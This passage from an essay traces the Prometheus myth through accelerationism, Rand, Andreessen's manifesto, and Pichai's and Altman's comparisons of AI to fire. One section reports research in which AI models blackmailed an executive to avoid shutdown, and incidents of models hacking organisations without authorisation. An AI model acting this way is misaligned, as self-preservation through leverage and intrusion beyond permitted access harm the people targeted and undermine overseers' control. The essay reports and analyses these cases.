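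Brassier also supports this reply by arguing, following Hegel, that thinking itself upsets equilibrium. To understand anything, a mind has to set itself against it and pull it apart before putting it back together, so someone who wanted to leave every equilibrium alone would have to stop thinking. He answers the worry about standpoints by arguing that rules arise out of physical patterns in nature and change over history, so people can study themselves as natural objects and still hold one another to reasons.

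This answers the claim that the given is sacred. Smallpox was as given as death, and anyone who wants to keep death because it is given has to explain why it was acceptable to eradicate smallpox. But Dupuy's word "fragile" can also be read without theology. A person who takes apart a system that nobody fully understands may do damage that nobody can repair. The safe dose of a drug is a limit, even though it is neither sacred nor fixed in advance by any argument. Brassier's definition allows such limits, since it rules out only those assumed beforehand, but it doesn't help anyone find them before someone gets hurt. Brassier himself calls the changes "savage and violent" in his examples of remade people, which he takes from the novels of J. G. Ballard.

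The *Radical Philosophy* reviewer asks who the "we" in Brassier's opening question refers to. Marx had asked Proudhon much the same question. Brassier concedes that a full theory would need to analyse the biological, economic and historical processes that produce rational agents, but he does not provide that analysis.

O'Sullivan raises a different difficulty, from Buddhism. On the Buddhist view, it is a given that nothing lasts, but this causes suffering only in someone who wants things to last. A person could then escape the suffering by changing what they want, without altering their body.

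*What's wrong with Prometheanism?*, an essay on the left-wing site libcom, turns the charge of hidden religion back on the Prometheans. It compares them to atheists who remove God and put Man, or technology, in his place. The comparison fits some of the manifesto's language better than it fits Brassier, who asks for no reverence towards humanity as it is and expects reason to revise its own rules.

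### Galt's fire and Andreessen's lightning

The free-market Prometheus is older than either of these essays. In *Atlas Shrugged* (1957), by the Russian-born American novelist and defender of capitalism Ayn Rand, inventors and industrialists go on strike against a society that lives off them. Their leader, John Galt, has designed a motor that runs on static electricity from the air, but abandons it so that nobody else can profit from it. One of his allies calls him Prometheus "who changed his mind". In this version of the myth, Prometheus breaks his chains after centuries of vultures and withdraws his fire until people call them off.

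Rand borrows openly from the myth but changes nearly everything in it. Galt sets terms for sharing his fire, whereas the Prometheus of the tragedy gives it out of pity. Zeus is absent, and the people who received the fire torment the man who gave it. Marx had compared the worker to the Titan on the rock, but Rand gives that role to the factory owner. Her Prometheus is closer to Goethe's, who owes nobody for his hearth, though the resemblance doesn't establish influence.

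Galt reappears in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023 by Marc Andreessen, a leading venture capitalist who helped write one of the first popular web browsers. It ends with a list of more than fifty "patron saints" whose work, Andreessen says, will turn any reader into a techno-optimist. The list includes John Galt, a character in Rand's novel, but not Rand herself. It also includes Bertrand Russell, despite his having written *Icarus*.

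Galt's influence on Andreessen is documented, but Andreessen does not adopt Galt's heroic Prometheus. He mentions Prometheus once, near the beginning of his manifesto, among the lies he thinks people have been told about technology. The myth, he writes, "haunts our nightmares" in updated forms such as Frankenstein, Oppenheimer and the Terminator. This is the cautionary Prometheus, which he had also blamed for fear of machines a few months earlier in his essay "Why AI Will Save the World". He could have used the heroic version instead, but he does not seem to want to revive it.

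Yet much of the manifesto sounds like the heroic version of the myth, though these passages don't name Prometheus. Andreessen says that the precautionary principle, the rule that developers should show a new technology is safe before they spread it, would have stopped almost all progress "since man first harnessed fire". He writes that we are not primitives who cower before the lightning bolt, and that "the lightning works for us". This strongly resembles Shelley's image of lightning as the slave of liberated humanity, but nothing in the manifesto shows that Andreessen had Shelley in mind.

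Andreessen openly draws on another source. Just before the passage about lightning, he paraphrases "a manifesto of a different time and place", in which technology must violently assault the unknown and force it to bow before man. The original is the 1909 Futurist manifesto by Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, an Italian poet who celebrated speed and war and later supported Mussolini. Marinetti is also on Andreessen's list of saints. Andreessen calls humans "the apex predator" and does not ask for the moral change that Shelley put first. He says he takes people as they are and relies on markets, which don't require anyone to be well intentioned.

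This also limits how far Andreessen counts as a Promethean in Brassier's sense. He believes that more technology can solve any material problem, and in one heading he promises "technological supermen". But he also claims to hold what the economist Thomas Sowell calls the constrained vision, which starts from the fixed flaws of human nature, so he treats people as more or less limited.

The closest parallel to Prometheus's gift in the manifesto is the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology keep only about 2 percent of the value it produces. Andreessen concludes that innovation in a market is "inherently philanthropic". If the estimate is right, it is a good answer to anyone who thinks inventors keep most of the benefit, but it does not show how the other 98 percent is divided, which is what Marx wanted to know about Proudhon's Prometheus. Steinhoff and Kjøsen,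 who study Marxism and transhumanism together, observe that people tend to confuse the Promethean project of improving human life through technology with the accumulation of capital.

Two more of the saints on Andreessen's list are the pseudonymous Twitter accounts @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, whose owners founded effective accelerationism (e/acc). The movement spread on Twitter from 2022 and advocates developing AI as fast as possible, with little regulation. Andreessen's list shows his sympathy with e/acc, but it isn't evidence that the movement's founders invoked Prometheus in their own writing.

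### Replies to the accelerationists

Alexander Galloway, who teaches media theory at New York University, gave the left-wing version a mocking name in *Brometheanism*. He likes the ambition of Williams and Srnicek but thinks they have mistaken a tactic for a strategy. He argues that capitalism already tends to accelerate, so pushing it along helps it, and that technology entrepreneurs would be delighted to see the left try. His main charge is elitism. Some people can speed up only because others do low-paid work, and those who suffer most are not "young white male academics living in England".

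Williams and Srnicek have a partial answer in *Inventing the Future* (2015), which combines automation with a shorter working week and a basic income for everyone, so people who lose their jobs to machines would at least have something to live on. Galloway objects that automation also changes the work that remains, by removing skill from it and moving menial tasks abroad, and that Williams and Srnicek hardly specify which machines they mean. These objections are stronger than his remark about who the accelerationists are, because who they are would not make them wrong.

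Galloway also asks who decides. If Prometheanism means using technology to overcome natural limits, the hydrogen bomb and the contraceptive pill are equally Promethean. An accelerationist could reply that every political theory faces this problem, but people who call for maximal mastery owe a fuller answer than most. Galloway finds his own answer at the end of Plato's version of the myth, where everyone receives respect and justice. He prefers the xenofeminists, who embrace technology in order to abolish gender and want a universal politics built from below. This preference suggests that he objects to only one kind of Prometheanism.

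Stanford Humanities Center's *A Tale of Two Prometheuses in Many Parts* makes a related complaint, that accelerationists revive Prometheus "without ever asking which Prometheus they want". One is the "mechanical" Prometheus of Proudhon and Soviet planners, who stands for ever-higher output and the domination of nature. The essayist prefers Shelley's, who changes how people treat one another and makes tools serve that change. *A Tale of Two Prometheuses (II)*, also from the Center and by the same writer, says the 2013 manifesto's talk of mastery could pass for a Silicon Valley start-up's advertising copy.

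The question is fair, and the manifesto does not answer it. But the essayist makes Shelley seem kinder to nature than he is in the fourth act of *Prometheus Unbound*. The essayist favours a "solar communism" with renewable energy and new farming everywhere, but admits that this would also need planning on an enormous scale and calls it a Promethean project too. Williams and Srnicek could reply that they were asking for this kind of project, and that local assemblies will not build it.

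By the middle of the 2020s few people on the left still made that reply. Benjamin Noys, the British critic who coined "accelerationism" in 2010 as a term of criticism, tried to explain why in *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, an essay published in *e-flux* in November 2025. Noys (2025) argues that accelerationists rightly attacked the left's fear of technology but merely reversed it, making technology into a mythic force and losing sight of who controls it. He adds that they depended on blogs and Twitter, and faded as those platforms decayed. He allows that a supporter might describe accelerationism more favourably, as an avant-garde that put technology at the centre of debate and could then leave with honour.

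Noys's charge of myth-making fits the manifesto's slogans better than Brassier's essay, which names a thesis after Prometheus and then argues for it. The rest of his account is harder to dispute. According to Noys, the word "accelerationism" survives among far-right extremists, who use it for violence meant to hasten social collapse, and in the upper levels of the corporate world, as e/acc.

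## AI as fire: from Pichai's remark to Altman's answer (2018 to 2026)

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, made the best-known comparison of AI with fire almost in passing, while taking questions in San Francisco on 19 January 2018 at an event staged by the broadcaster MSNBC and the technology site Recode. He called AI one of the most important things humanity is working on, and then "more profound than, I don't know, electricity or fire". Recode's Kara Swisher, one of the two moderators, protested that fire is pretty good. "Well, it kills people, too," Pichai answered, in an exchange that Gizmodo reported the next month. He added that people learn to harness fire for humanity's benefit but have to overcome its downsides too, according to Android Authority's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says artificial intelligence is like fire* (2018).

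Five days later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Pichai left out the "I don't know". CNN's *Google CEO* (2018) quotes him calling AI "probably the most important thing humanity has ever worked on" and "something more profound than electricity or fire". Some outlets have since quoted the Davos sentence as his remark to Swisher. He made the comparison again at Davos in January 2020 (Bloomberg, *Google CEO thinks AI will be more a profound change than fire*, 2020). In April 2023 he told CBS's *60 Minutes* that AI goes beyond fire because it "gets to the essence of what intelligence is" (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

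Pichai gave fuller reasons in June 2025, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him whether AI might come to outrank every invention since the start of farming. Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai* shows him first wondering whether he is biased towards recent things. He had felt sure that anaesthesia was the greatest invention ever when he thought about an operation he had needed two years earlier. He then stood by his old remark, arguing that AI is advancing fast with no clear ceiling, can improve itself, and speeds up the making of everything else. Fire has never improved itself, but it did help people make other things, including pottery and steel, which would not exist without it.

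So Pichai ranks AI above fire largely for reasons that suggest it is unlike fire. He mostly uses fire as a measure of importance, and uses it as a guide to how a dangerous technology behaves only in his reply to Swisher. He does not name Prometheus in any of these remarks. Kant had linked Prometheus with electricity long before, but nothing suggests that Pichai was thinking of Kant.

### What AI shares with fire

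A metaphor's mapping is the set of features it carries over from one thing to another. The mapping from fire to AI is richer than Pichai's offhand tone suggests.

Fire is a general-purpose tool that people use to cook, heat their homes, clear land, smelt metal and keep animals away. The language models behind products such as ChatGPT are similarly general, and the same model can draft a contract, write software or explain a blood test. This makes both hard to regulate as single things. Governments regulate fire through separate laws on stoves, kilns, forests and arson rather than through one general law.

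Fire also spreads without being used up. Thomas Jefferson said the same of ideas in a letter of 1813, comparing them to a candle that can light another without losing its own light. An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which anyone with the file can copy exactly. Running the copy still takes chips and electricity, just as a new fire still needs wood, so a model may be nearly free to copy but expensive to use.

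People made fire safer through practice, though it still kills. After the Great Fire of 1666 destroyed most of the old City of London, Parliament required new houses there to be built of brick or stone. Nobody understood combustion then, because chemists discovered oxygen only in the 1770s. This supports the optimist's case by suggesting that people can learn to live with a powerful process long before they can explain it.

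The last shared feature, that the technology belongs to the whole species, is the most doubtful. Every known society uses fire, and nobody has to pay for the right to use it. But a handful of companies train the leading AI models and decide who may use them. The metaphor therefore works better as a demand that AI belong to everyone than as a description of AI today.

In Pichai's comparison, people learn to handle fire, and nobody gives it to them. Naming Prometheus adds a giver and gods who want to keep fire from people. Pichai's comparison raises the practical question of how to benefit from fire without being burned, but in the heroic version of the myth, anyone who wants to restrict access to fire is siding with Zeus.

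### Altman and the gift

Sam Altman's answer to *Vanity Fair* in October 2026 shows both additions. The interviewer asked him about his personal mission and how he would like history to remember him. *Sam Altman Thinks He’s the Prometheus of Silicon Valley* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that he said it would be fine if the history books left him out, but he hoped they would say that OpenAI had made sure AI empowered every person. He compared AI to fire or electricity and wanted it to be "something that people were given" rather than something that happened to them. When the interviewer remarked that this figure was essentially Prometheus, Altman agreed that it was "closer to that than other things you could come up with for sure".

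The headline on Yildirim's article is stronger than the exchange, because Altman accepted a comparison that somebody else proposed, and he hedged it. But the myth fit his own description, which already had a giver and a grateful public. He also described a group like the gods who kept fire from humans. Many people in Silicon Valley, he said, had believed that "only a small priesthood should get access to AI" and would decide, as benevolent dictators, how everyone else benefited. Yildirim connects this to the fear of a "permanent underclass" shut out of the best models. She says Altman's rival Anthropic revived the fear earlier in 2026 by offering its Mythos model only to selected government bodies and companies, while the public got a weaker version called Fable.

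The myth fits this dispute badly in one respect, because the heroic version has no character who withholds a gift to protect the people who would receive it. Zeus in the tragedy wants to destroy the human race, whereas companies that hold back a model say they are protecting people from it, though they may be wrong or may be protecting their own position. The closest parallel to these companies is Hesiod's Prometheus, who tells his brother to accept nothing from Zeus.

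Altman acknowledges that wide access to AI will cause harm. He told *Vanity Fair* that open models, whose weights anyone can download and run, will bring a "tidal wave of cybersecurity problems". He would still not ban them, and thinks society will have to put up with "fairly severe cyber incidents" in return for the liberty they bring. He made a similar case to Politico at about the same time. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*, quotes him as saying that he would refuse severe restrictions on access even if they meant no scams or major hacks, because he expects people to do "orders of magnitude" more good than harm. He thinks the world should accept "bounded risks", the ones people understand, but not "the really catastrophic risk".

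This is a reasonable distinction, and it makes Altman less of a rebel than the comparison with Prometheus implies. Quiroz-Gutierrez also reports that OpenAI had backed a California law requiring AI companies to publish safety plans and report any loss of control over a model. OpenAI asked for the law to also cover monitoring during development. Its president, Greg Brockman, had just signed a voluntary agreement on standards at the White House.

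Altman's account also differs from *Prometheus Bound*, where the giver suffers physically for his gift. In Altman's account "society" bears the harm, which in practice means whoever owns the computers that get hacked. This is closer to Hesiod, where humanity suffers. *Vanity Fair* named Altman first in its list of the new establishment. LiFO's Greek report on the list, *Από τον Oppenheimer στον Προμηθέα* (2026), asks who gave a few companies the right to decide how much risk everyone else can bear. The caption under his portrait notes that he warns about concentrated power in AI and suggests that his own position lets him see the problem well.

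Altman would reply that restricting AI is also a choice made on other people's behalf. He told Politico that things can go "horribly wrong" if people are shut out of the power and control over the future that they ought to have. That is true, so withholding AI is not neutral. But it doesn't show that a company selling AI should set the balance between access and restriction, any more than the priesthood should.

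Two other large AI projects are named after Prometheus, with less of an argument behind the name. In November 2025 the *New York Times* reported that Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, would help run Project Prometheus, a start-up with $6.2 billion in funding that applies AI to engineering and manufacturing. Meta, the owner of Facebook, named a one-gigawatt data centre in Ohio Prometheus and planned to switch it on in 2026. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced the data centre in July 2025 together with a larger one called Hyperion, after another Titan, and promised more "titan clusters". This suggests that Meta chose the name to convey size rather than to refer to Prometheus stealing fire or giving it to humans.

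### Where the comparison breaks down

Fire has no goals and burns whatever is next to it, so a strip of bare ground will stop it. People who worry about advanced AI are concerned about systems that would pursue goals and look for ways around barriers.

In "Why AI Will Save the World" (June 2023), Marc Andreessen denied that there was anything to worry about. He wrote that AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. It "doesn't want, it doesn't have goals", and it is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. If he is right, AI is like fire in this respect and the objection fails. But his conclusion that AI will not decide to kill anyone is less reassuring than he intends, because fire kills people without deciding to, as Pichai's answer to Swisher implies.

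Later evidence has made the claim about goals harder to defend. In *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), researchers at Anthropic put sixteen models from several companies in charge of email at invented firms. In one test, the model read that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and a Google model each threatened to expose him in 96 percent of runs. The researchers had designed the situation to leave the models few other options, and they reported no such case in real use.

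By the autumn of 2026, incidents had involved real organisations as well as invented firms. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the Australian government without authorisation. Anthropic had found four cases in which its models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

None of this shows that a model wants things as an animal does, and Andreessen could say that the models were only carrying out tasks people had set them. That would defend his comparison of AI to a toaster, but not the comparison with fire. A program that pursues an assigned task through several steps can try to get past a safeguard that is in its way, whether or not it feels anything. Whoever is responsible for containing it has to plan for that, unlike someone building a fireplace.

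Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who campaigns on the risks of AI, raises a different objection in *Life 3.0* (2017). He describes how people learned to live with fire through repeated mistakes, which led them to invent fire extinguishers, alarms and fire brigades. He thinks this worked because the mistakes were small enough to survive. London, for example, could rebuild in brick after its great fire because the rest of England had not burned. With nuclear weapons or superhuman AI, a single mistake might be too large to survive, so people would have to get it right the first time.

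OpenAI's case for learning through release partly answers this. In "Planning for AGI and beyond" (February 2023), an essay about artificial general intelligence (AI that is generally smarter than humans), Altman argued that releasing successively stronger systems gives people and institutions time to adapt. A company that kept its work secret until the end would force everyone to adjust at once, and it would have learned much less about what goes wrong. After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI said it had paused training for two weeks, and it announced new security protocols, just as people learned to handle fire by making new rules after accidents they survived.

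Tegmark can accept all of that, since his claim is about accidents that nobody survives, and Altman also says that such risks are unacceptable. Altman's 2023 essay even allows that the balance between the benefits and risks of release could shift, and that OpenAI would then change its approach. They disagree about whether anyone can tell in advance which kind of accident is coming. Altman's rule is to accept the risks that people understand, but learning from surprises is useful mainly where they don't yet understand the risks. Releasing models step by step helps if the dangers grow gradually and weak systems fail in the same ways as strong ones. If a strong system fails in a new way, a long record of small accidents may only make people overconfident.

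Pichai also told Fridman that if the chance of disaster became high, all of humanity would unite to prevent it, so the danger would partly correct itself. Haldane reasoned similarly in 1923, when he expected worse weapons to force nations into peace. This reasoning depends on people seeing the danger while they can still act.

A simpler complaint is that OpenAI sells access. Prometheus gave fire away and could not take it back, and anyone who had it could light another fire. ChatGPT customers get answers from a model that stays on OpenAI's computers, at a price and on terms the company can change. Rand's John Galt, who shares his fire only on his own conditions, is a closer match in that respect.

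The usual reply is that cheap access is good enough. People pay for matches without feeling that anyone has kept fire from them. ChatGPT has a free version, and in June 2025 Altman wrote that intelligence "too cheap to meter" was within reach. In August 2025, OpenAI released two open models that people can run on their own machines without asking permission. These are much more like fire, and no one can recall them once they are released, which is why Altman expects severe cyber incidents from open models.

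The reply is good on price but leaves open the question of control. OpenAI can cut off a criminal's access to a model on its own computers, but it can also cut off anyone else it chooses. It can do neither with an open model. A company can try to offer some of each, as OpenAI does, but it cannot claim that a service it can revoke is as generous as a gift it cannot take back.

### Fire in the public's own comparisons

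Unlike the company heads who compare AI to fire, the American public mostly uses other metaphors. For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) recruited 12,933 Americans online between May 2023 and August 2024, about a thousand in each of twelve months, and asked them to complete the line "AI is like" with the best metaphor for how AI works and to give a reason. Removing unusable answers, including 276 that looked as if a chatbot had written them, left 11,790. Software grouped these by similarity of meaning into 50 clusters, which the researchers merged by hand into 20 main metaphors.

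Tools and brains were the most common metaphors, at 10 percent each, followed by search engines at 9 percent, and assistants and robots at 8 percent each. Genies made up 4 percent and gods 1 percent. Over the period, people became more likely to compare AI to a teacher or a friend and less likely to compare it to a computer or a search engine. The share of metaphors that treated AI as human-like rose by 34 percent. If anything, people were moving towards comparisons with persons and away from impersonal ones like fire. Cheng and colleagues call their sample nationally representative, including in education, but by their own figures about two-thirds had at least a bachelor's degree, well above the share among American adults.

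Fire is not among the 20 metaphors, but it appears in one of the published answers. The respondent expected AI to make everybody lazier and less capable, and compared this to giving a caveman an object that makes fires and wheels "without giving him the opportunity to learn for themselves". The respondent objects to the act of giving, which is the part of the Prometheus story that Altman likes best.

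Fifty-seven answers, or half a percent, also compared AI to a thief, but unlike Prometheus, this thief robs people rather than gods. The respondents who chose this metaphor meant that AI takes writers' and artists' work, or other people's jobs. They trusted AI less than other respondents did, even after the researchers allowed for age, sex, race and how often people used it.

That last result cannot show that metaphors shape opinion, or that calling AI a new fire makes people readier to accept it. Each person chose a metaphor and then answered questions about trust, so someone who already distrusted AI may have picked an unflattering comparison. Cheng and colleagues say that their data do not allow causal conclusions. The choice of metaphor also explained little. Age, sex, race, frequency of use and the date of the survey accounted for 12 percent of the variation in trust, and adding the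 20 metaphors raised that to 15 percent.

Cheng and colleagues cite experiments on another subject, crime, in which people who read about it as a virus were more inclined to favour rehabilitation than people who read about it as a beast. Others have tried to repeat that result, with mixed success. To find out whether comparing AI to fire has any such effect, researchers would have to show the comparison to some participants, chosen at random, and then ask all of them how freely companies should release AI.
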